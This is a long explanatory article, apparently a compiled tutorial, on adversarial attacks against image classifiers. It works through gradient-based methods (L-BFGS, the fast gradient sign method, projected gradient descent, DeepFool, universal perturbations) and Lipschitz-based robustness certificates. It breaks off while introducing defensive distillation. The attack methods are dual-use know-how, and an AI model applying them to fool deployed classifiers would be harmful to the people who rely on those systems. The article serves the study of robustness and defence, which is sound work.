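# Adversarial attacks on neural networks: how the equations of a trained model let an attacker compute inputs that make it fail

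## A trained network written out as equations

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to its input that makes the output wrong. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier puts the picture in a different category. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for such an altered picture. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates early cases to 2004, when researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for the simple linear classifiers then used in spam filters.

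A trained network is a formula with all its parameters filled in, so an attacker can usually calculate an input that makes it fail rather than rely on luck to find one. The calculation is much like the one that set the parameters during training.

### Layers, scores and loss

A network takes a list of numbers, x, and computes another list from it. For a grey picture, x holds the brightness of each pixel. The network works in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers coming into it, adds a constant to each sum, and replaces any negative result with zero. The replacement step is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), short for "rectified linear unit". If the matrix W holds a layer's weights and the list b holds its constants, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), and a classifier with K layers is

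f(x; θ) = W<sub>K</sub> ReLU( … ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) … ) + b<sub>K</sub>

Here θ stands for all the weights and constants. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew wide attention to deep networks, has about 60 million of them. The last layer usually has no ReLU. It produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer.

Training also requires a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. To compute the usual loss, we first convert the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

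Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, use an invented network that is small enough to work by hand. Its inputs are a person's age a, in years, and income b, in thousands of dollars. Its outputs are a loan-approval score and a premium to charge on the loan:

score = ReLU(−1.7a + 1.0b + 3)

premium = ReLU(2.0a − 1.3b + 3)

The sums inside the brackets are the pre-activations. For a 25-year-old earning $40,000, they are −42.5 + 40 + 3 = 0.5 and 50 − 52 + 3 = 1. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the network returns a score of 0.5 and a premium of 1.

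### Training varies the weights, an attack varies the input

In lecture notes from MIT, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put the two calculations next to each other. Training holds the data fixed and searches for weights that make the loss small:

minimise over θ: loss(θ, x, y)

where y is the correct label, and the loss is averaged over the whole training set. An attack holds the weights fixed and searches for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the input, that makes the loss large:

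maximise over δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Both searches usually follow a gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each adjustable number. In the loan network, the score near the 25-year-old is w₁a + w₂b + 3, with w₁ = −1.7 and w₂ = 1.0. Its rate of change with respect to the weight w₁ is the age a, which is 25, and its rate of change with respect to a is w₁, which is −1.7. Someone training the network uses the first rate, while an attacker uses the second, along with the matching rate for income, w₂, to find that lowering the stated age by a year adds 1.7 to the score and an extra thousand dollars of income adds 1.0.

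In a deep network, backpropagation computes gradients by starting at the loss and working back through the layers with the chain rule. At each layer it zeroes the gradient entries whose ReLU is off, computes the gradient for that layer's weights, and multiplies by the transposed weight matrix to reach the previous layer. During training, the backward pass can stop after computing the gradient for the first layer's weights. An attack needs one more multiplication, by the transpose of W₁, to get the input gradient. The software that trained the network can therefore also compute the directions in which to attack it, using about as much computation as a training step.

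Mądry and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are to be expected, because ordinary training makes the average loss small on typical data without accounting for the worst input near a typical one. This explains why such errors can remain after training, but not why they lie so close to almost every picture.

### Straight pieces and kinks

ReLU follows one of two formulas: z when z is positive, and 0 otherwise. Once it is settled which ReLUs are on and which are off, every layer reduces to multiplying and adding, and so does the whole network. It becomes a single linear formula,

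f(x) = Ax + c

with a matrix A and a constant c that depend only on the list of ons and offs. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses the standard name for that list, an activation pattern. The formula holds until some ReLU switches, which happens where its pre-activation equals zero. That place is a kink. Within a region the pre-activation is itself a linear function of the input, so finding the kink means solving a linear equation.

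The loan network shows this in full. Sotoudeh and Thakur follow a person who is 20 and earns $30,000, and whose income rises steadily to $50,000 at age 30. Let t run from 0 to 1 over those ten years, so that a = 20 + 10t and b = 30 + 20t. Substituting these into the pre-activations gives

−1.7(20 + 10t) + (30 + 20t) + 3 = −1 + 3t

2.0(20 + 10t) − 1.3(30 + 20t) + 3 = 4 − 6t

The first is zero at t = 1/3 and the second at t = 2/3. These values of t give the (age, income) points (23.3, 36.7) and (26.7, 43.3).

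| t | Age | Income ($1,000s) | Pre-activations | Score | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | −1 and 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 and −2 | 2 | 0 |

Up to the first kink, only the premium unit is on and the score stays at zero. Between the kinks both units are on, and after the second kink only the score unit is on. The input gradient is constant within each stretch and jumps at the kinks. On the first stretch the gradient of the score is zero, so someone trying to raise the score by following the gradient from (20, 30) would get no direction, although the score starts to climb a short distance away.

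The same method works on deep networks, one layer at a time. If a pre-activation has the value p at one end of a line and q at the other, it crosses zero a fraction −p/(q − p) of the way along. Sotoudeh and Thakur cut the line at every zero crossing in the first layer. The layer maps each piece to another straight segment, which they cut at the second layer's crossings, and so on through the last layer. The calculation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

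They applied the exact calculation to a network from the ACAS Xu family, which advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Along one line of approaching positions, the network advised "weak left" at every sampled point. The exact calculation found a band between the sampled points where the advice was "strong left". Even a carefully chosen set of test inputs can miss an error in the same way.

A network with s ReLUs could in principle have 2<sup>s</sup> activation patterns, but far fewer occur near any given input. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the number of linear pieces along a line should grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, under mild conditions on the weights. A single linear formula therefore holds over long stretches of input space, which helps explain why a gradient measured at one point is often a good guide to the network's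 behavior a short step away. The kinks where these pieces meet are also useful to an attacker because their positions depend on the weights, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) is part of a line of work that recovers weights from them.

### How large a change is

An attack that replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck proves nothing, so the attacker has to work within a budget, written ε: the largest perturbation that the rules of the test allow. Measuring a perturbation takes a norm, and two norms cover most of the literature:

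L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …

L2 is ordinary length. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every coordinate at once, each by at most ε.

The best attack depends on the norm. The 20-year-old's first pre-activation is −1, and the attacker wants the smallest change that raises it to zero. Under L-infinity, the attacker moves both inputs by the full ε, each in the direction that helps, which raises the pre-activation by (1.7 + 1.0)ε. So ε must be 1/2.7, or about 0.37, which makes the person about four and a half months younger and $370 richer. Under L2, the best change is proportional to the weights and raises the pre-activation by √(1.7² + 1.0²)ε, so ε must be about 0.51.

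Mądry and colleagues give the general rule for a linear formula. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε (an L-infinity limit of ε), the result can shift by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and weights averaging 0.1 in size, changing every input by 0.01 can move the result by about 0.78.

The figure 784 is the number of pixels in an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, each 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled photographs, and its contest uses 1,000 of its categories.

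A budget chosen for one dataset or norm does not carry over to another. If each of n coordinates changes by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n. That is 28ε on MNIST, about 55ε on CIFAR-10 (which has three colour values per pixel), and about 388ε for an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels.

Both norms only crudely measure how noticeable a change is to a person. Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixels a great deal but hardly affects how it looks. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the perturbations that these norms fail to capture.

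### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce a wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. This is harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and can run backpropagation directly. NIST acknowledges that this is a strong assumption but explains that making it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

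A black-box attacker who can read the model's scores can still estimate a gradient. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, divides the change in the score by the change in the pixel, and repeats this for every other pixel. For an MNIST digit, this simple method takes 784 extra queries to estimate a single gradient. An attacker who sees only the final label has less information and must search along the boundary between two answers. Even so, NIST reports that recent techniques can succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also compute the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

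### The attacker's problem and the defender's

With a norm and a budget in hand, there are two ways to write down what the attacker is trying to do. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, sort attacks into families accordingly. A fixed-budget attack solves

maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and a minimum-norm attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the answer on x + δ being wrong

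In both cases, every pixel of x + δ must stay between the darkest and brightest values so that the result is a valid picture. A targeted attack requires the model to output a class the attacker chose, instead of any wrong class.

The minimum-norm problem is harder because, as *AttackBench* (2024) points out, gradient descent cannot handle its constraint directly. The constraint depends only on whether the model's answer is right or wrong, so there is no slope to follow. The first attack algorithms avoided this by adding a smooth penalty to the quantity being minimised.

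The loss in the fixed-budget problem has a slope everywhere except at the kinks, but it measures error only indirectly. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have more. With a lower loss, the answer may be right or wrong. Some attacks therefore use the correct logit minus the largest other logit, which becomes negative exactly when the answer becomes wrong.

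The defender has to show that no successful δ exists. Write z<sub>y</sub> for the logit of the correct class and z<sub>j</sub> for that of any other class. The defender needs

z<sub>y</sub>(x + δ) − z<sub>j</sub>(x + δ) > 0 for every j and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A proof of this for a given input is called a certificate. The attacker needs to find only one δ that works, while the defender has to rule out infinitely many. One successful attack shows that no certificate exists for that input, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor.

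Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close each came to the best result that any of the tested attacks had achieved. On CIFAR-10, a respected attack called APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, although the method was nominally the same. They attributed such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A defender who used the second library would have concluded that the model was much safer than it was.

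A proof is possible because the network is piecewise linear. It has finitely many activation patterns, and within each one the defender's question involves only linear formulas. Exact solvers use shortcuts to search these patterns, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### The Lipschitz constant

A cheaper kind of proof asks how fast the output can possibly change. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K for which

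‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v

When inputs and outputs are both measured in the L2 norm, K for a weighted-sum layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For ReLU, K is 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a perturbation of length r changes the first layer's output by at most K₁r, the second layer's by at most K₂K₁r, and so on. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on K for the whole network.

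In the loan network the constant is about 3.09, and the output can change that fast when both units are on and age rises while income falls. The person in the example moved in a different direction. Over the ten years the input travelled a distance of 22.4 and the output travelled 4.5, a ratio of 0.2. Even with only two units, the network is about fifteen times as sensitive in the worst direction as along this ordinary path.

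*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), shows how to derive a robustness certificate from a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the correct logit exceeds a rival logit by m, and the difference between the two has Lipschitz constant K. A perturbation of length r can reduce this difference by at most Kr, so no perturbation shorter than m/K can make the rival logit the larger one. No perturbation shorter than the smallest m/K over all rivals can therefore change the prediction.

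For standard networks the radius is usually far too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for AlexNet's eight weighted layers, and the product of these is about 793,000. The difference between two logits can change at most √2 times as fast as the whole list of logits, so even a comfortable lead of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009. That is far less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital picture, which is about 0.004 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds guarantee that there are none nearby.

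The product is so large partly because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues cite a calculation for very wide layers whose directions are random and unrelated, where the true constant is smaller than the product by a factor of about π for each layer after the first. For eight layers, that would reduce 793,000 to roughly 260. The layers of a trained network are related, however, so the lower figure is not a guaranteed bound.

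Computing the exact constant would remove the guesswork, but Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that this is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size. For three-layer ReLU networks, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes. Luo and colleagues point out that self-attention, a core component of today's language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs in its standard form, because its sensitivity keeps growing as the input values get larger. A bound on a self-attention layer can therefore hold only within a stated range of inputs.

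## The first attacks on image classifiers, computed from the gradient

The earliest computed attacks were on spam filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied naive Bayes, the standard spam-filtering method of the time. It gives each word a number, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer wants to bring the total below the threshold with as little change as possible. If the spammer can only add words, and each word counts as an equal change, the solution is to start with the words that have the most negative numbers. In a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack. After the spammer added up to 20 words per message, it missed all 481. A filter built to counter this particular strategy missed 93.

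Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, cites a 2013 test of a malware detector in which the strongest attack its designers could think of worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli object that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure revealed little about a nonlinear one.

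In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to attack detectors that look for malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords, but removing them may corrupt the file. Each step of the attack moved down the gradient of the detector's "malicious" score. If a step exceeded the limit on changes to the file, the attack moved back to that limit. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, almost always failed after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords.

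Neural networks seemed much more robust because their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. The loan applicant faced the same problem on the first stretch of the earlier example. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the search could continue and fooled the networks more often.

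### The ostrich pictures

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its class. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible.

Their attack was a targeted, minimum-norm one, which looked for the smallest δ that made the network answer l, the class the attacker wants. Since that constraint has no slope to follow, they replaced it with a penalty:

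minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(θ, x + δ, l), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

This loss treats l as the correct label, so reducing it makes the classifier favour l. The number c sets how much weight is given to keeping the perturbation small. Szegedy and colleagues varied c to find the smallest perturbation that still produced l. For each c, they used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. This procedure would solve the original problem exactly if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but a network's loss is not, so a smaller perturbation than the one it returns may exist.

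On AlexNet, they chose pictures at random and set "ostrich" as the target. The network gave that label to every altered picture they printed. They measured distortion as the square root of the mean squared change in pixel value. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is an L2 distance of about 2.5. The product of AlexNet's layer bounds certified a radius of only about 0.000009 for a picture whose correct label had a comfortable lead. Neither calculation establishes whether an adversarial example exists at distances between those two figures.

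In the MNIST experiments, which compared these perturbations with random noise, the direction of a perturbation mattered much more than its size. Two small networks, which used a smooth S-shaped function in place of ReLU, misclassified about 1.6% of test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced their accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve, was far less harmful. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it caused no errors on the training digits. With a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%.

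A linear classifier with no hidden layers failed at a distortion of 0.062, so depth was not the cause. A strong penalty on large weights raised the distortion needed to fool the classifier to 0.14, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

### The first transfer measurements

Szegedy and colleagues also tested adversarial examples computed for one model on other models. In one experiment, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits.

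| Test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed for C, distortion 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Computed for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations computed for model A barely affected model C. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them without changing their direction, C's error rose to 43%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. A likely reason is that a minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary of the model under attack, and another model's boundary is often slightly farther in the same direction.

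In a larger comparison of six models, a few of the transfer rates mostly reflect errors that the models also make on unaltered digits. For example, the linear classifier with the strongest weight penalty misclassified 22.7% of the digits altered to fool the one with the weakest penalty, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

Biggio and colleagues had tested a more practical form of transfer, in which the attacker did not know the detector's weights but could collect 100 files, label them with the detector's answers and train a substitute. Attacks computed on the substitute worked only slightly less often than attacks computed with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli argue that minimal perturbations are useful for measuring sensitivity, but that a security test should assume an attacker who changes the input as much as allowed to get a confident wrong answer.

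### Many small changes in the same direction

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form extremely rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. It starts from the rule for linear formulas given earlier. Under an L-infinity budget, the most damaging perturbation of a weighted sum with weights w is

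δ = ε sign(w)

which changes every input by the full ε, with the same sign as its weight. The resulting shift, written w·δ, is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007. Each input then contributes 0.00007, and the aligned perturbation shifts the sum by 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.00007, or about 0.027, which is 388 times smaller. If the sum is a logit, the aligned perturbation multiplies the odds of that class against any other by about 36,000 (e to the power 10.5), while the random one changes them by about 3%. This explains why noise had little effect in the MNIST experiments.

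Goodfellow and colleagues then treated the network's loss as if it were linear near the picture. With g for the input gradient,

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε sign(g)

The attacker runs backpropagation once to compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, then raises or lowers each pixel value by ε according to the sign of its entry in g. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g.

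The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda, which the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labels "gibbon" after the attack. The attack changes each pixel value by ε = 0.007, which is about one step of an 8-bit brightness scale after GoogLeNet rescales the picture. A camera discards differences smaller than one step, so there is little reason for a classifier's label to depend on them.

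The method is exact for logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum and turns it into a probability for one of two classes. The loss always rises as the sum moves towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves it furthest in that direction causes the largest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s. A perturbation with ε = 0.25, which looked nothing like either digit, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

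A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The budget is also about four times the average distortion in the L-BFGS attack, which used far more computation on each picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same budget to attack a deep maxout network. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. The attacked network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Twelve such networks combined still misclassified 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve together, and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

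Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. This fits the linear explanation, because such a network does not keep getting more confident as the input moves in one direction. However, they could not get deep versions of the network to fit their training data well.

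### Does the linear explanation hold?

Goodfellow and colleagues supported their account by tracking the logits of one MNIST digit as they increased ε. The logits changed in clearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is evidence that adversarial examples don't lie only in tiny isolated pockets, but it doesn't show that a single linear formula holds all the way from the original image to the altered one.

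Sotoudeh and Thakur tested that assumption with their exact method for finding kinks. They drew a line from each picture to its fast-gradient-sign version, counted the linear pieces along it, and did the same for a line of equal length in a random direction. The lines crossed many pieces, and the attack direction usually crossed more than the random one. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of attack to random counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

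A path with many kinks could still be nearly straight if the slope changed little at each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradient on every piece of the path. The average relative error was more than 250%, and they concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation was false.

The network does not follow one linear formula between the two pictures, and the gradient at the start is a poor guide to how much the loss will rise. But the attack can still succeed if moving along the perturbation keeps increasing the loss for most of the path. The 250% relative error in the gradient doesn't show whether this happens. A gradient that keeps its direction but becomes three and a half times as long has that error, and the attack then does better than predicted, but a gradient that turns in a different direction can have the same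 error.

Another of their results counts against the claim that networks fail because they are "too linear". Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. A linear function is still safe if its slope is small enough, because the predicted rise in the loss depends on the sum of the absolute gradient entries. It still holds that small sensitivities can add up to a large sum in an input with many thousands of coordinates, but this doesn't explain why training leaves so many of them in place.

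### Projected gradient descent

If one linear formula held throughout the budget, a second gradient would add nothing to the first. Since the gradient changes along the way, an attacker can do better by taking smaller steps and recomputing it after each one. For an L-infinity budget, projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

1. Start at the original input x or at a random point within the budget.
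2. Use backpropagation to compute the input gradient g at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction given by sign(g).
4. If a coordinate is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. Do the same for any pixel outside the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, and keep the best point found.

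The fourth step is the projection. In symbols, the update is

x<sub>t+1</sub> = P(x<sub>t</sub> + α sign(g<sub>t</sub>))

where P returns a point to the nearest allowed one. For an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along g itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it becomes longer. The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing, because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

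Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors already worked this way. It took a gradient step of fixed length, then applied a projection if the file had moved too far. Biggio and Roli note that later researchers rediscovered the method for deep networks. The same loop also became the inner step of a method for training robust classifiers.

The loan network shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the attacker can change the age of the 20-year-old earning $30,000 by up to one year and the income by up to $1,000. At the original point, the score and its gradient are both zero, so PGD cannot move. If it starts instead at the random point (19.3, 30.5), the pre-activation is −32.81 + 30.5 + 3 = 0.69, so the ReLU is on and the gradient is (−1.7, 1.0). A step of 0.5 in each coordinate leads to (18.8, 31.0), which the projection moves back to (19, 31). The score is now −32.3 + 31 + 3 = 1.7,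 the highest possible within the budget. About 21% of random starting points in this budget have a nonzero gradient, so a few restarts will usually find one.

Even with restarts, PGD may stop at a local peak of the loss when there is a higher one elsewhere in the budget. Each step also requires another pass of backpropagation, so a 40-step attack takes about 40 times as much computation as the fast gradient sign method.

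### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

PGD needs a budget in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. For a two-class linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, whose answer depends on the sign of f, there is an exact formula. The boundary is where f = 0, and the shortest way to reach it is perpendicular to it:

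distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

This is the same calculation that gave 0.51 as the smallest L2 change needed to raise the loan applicant's pre-activation from −1 to zero.

For a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current point, jumps to where the boundary would be if the function were linear, and repeats the calculation there. This is a form of Newton's method for solving equations. With many classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class k:

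distance to k ≈ |z<sub>k</sub> − z<sub>c</sub>| / ‖∇z<sub>k</sub> − ∇z<sub>c</sub>‖₂

where z<sub>c</sub> is the logit of the original answer and ∇ denotes the input gradient. It moves towards the nearest boundary, recomputes all the distances, and stops when the answer changes. The final perturbation is 2% longer than the sum of the steps, to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

DeepFool uses the gradient itself and sets the size of each step by the estimated distance to a decision boundary, whereas repeated fast-gradient-sign steps have a fixed size and use only the signs of the gradient (*Security Matters*, 2018). DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. It isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, because each step relies on an estimate of the boundaries from the current point.

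Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared three attacks by the time each took on a single picture and by the L2 length of its perturbation as a share of the picture's L2 length.

| Classifier | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (0.11 s) | 100% (0.02 s) | 25% (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 12% (0.18 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (0.8 s) | 4.7% (0.08 s) | Not tested |

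The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which is designed for the L-infinity norm. The experiment also used one ε for every picture, large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of them, while DeepFool's perturbations could vary in size from picture to picture. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in the L-infinity norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

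The choice of attack also affected their conclusions about defences. They trained the CIFAR-10 network further on examples from the fast gradient sign method and measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra pass through the data.

### One perturbation for most pictures

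All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that would change a classifier's answer on most pictures. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training pictures. Whenever v doesn't change the answer on a picture, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, adds it to v, and projects v back to within the allowed size. It cycles through the pictures until v changes the answer on a large enough share of them.

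"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed a single perturbation v for each of six networks from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and tested it on 50,000 others. With an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the perturbations changed the networks' labels on between 77.8% and 93.7% of the test pictures. These figures include pictures that the network had already misclassified. With only 500 training pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still changed its label on more than 30% of new pictures.

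An attacker can compute such a perturbation once and then add it to any picture without computing another gradient. It also transfers to other networks. A perturbation computed for VGG-19, one of the six networks, changed at least 53% of the answers of each of the others. The one computed for GoogLeNet changed between 39% and 46% of the answers of the other five.

Random noise changes far fewer of a classifier's answers than a computed perturbation of the same size. On CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000 changed 85% of the answers. That length is about 4% of an average picture's. A random perturbation of the same length changed only 10%.

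To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many pictures. Each perturbation points straight across the nearest boundary. Most of them lay close to a small set of shared directions, whereas they would have spread out over all the available directions if the boundaries around different pictures were unrelated. The team then combined the 100 most important directions, out of roughly 150,000, at random into a perturbation of length 2,000, which changed nearly 38% of the answers on new pictures.

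Because the classifier has many such weak directions, training it to resist some perturbations does little to protect it from new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the network VGG-F further on pictures that contained universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation changed 76.2% of the network's answers, down from 93.7% before retraining. They repeated the procedure, and the next perturbation changed 80.0%.

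## Defensive distillation and other defences that only hid the gradient

Most of the attacks described so far follow the input gradient, so one way to defend a network is to make that gradient useless. Several published defences did this, often unintentionally, and their designers reported very low attack success rates. But the classifiers were still easy to fool, and attackers soon found other ways to compute the perturbations.

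### Training on softened probabilities

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation. It adapts a method for compressing a large network into a smaller one. The method adds a parameter T, the temperature, to the softmax, which is the step that turns logits into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / (e<sup>z₁/T</sup> + e<sup>z₂/T</sup> + …)

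The usual softmax has T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.51 and 0.49 at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on every training picture and record the probabilities at that temperature.
3. Train a second network, with the same architecture, on those probabilities instead of the labels, still at the high temperature.
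4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network classifies new pictures.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a plain label. A badly written 7, for example, might get a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on such probabilities to fit individual pictures less tightly. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities change more slowly with the input. They argued that training would build this lower sensitivity into the weights, so it would remain at T = 1. They acknowledged that this argument needed further formal analysis.

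Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack repeatedly uses gradients to find the pixels whose change would most favour the target class over the others, then changes them. It fails if the network still does not choose the target class after 112 input values have been changed. They ran it on 100 pictures from each dataset, with each of the nine wrong classes as a target.

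| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
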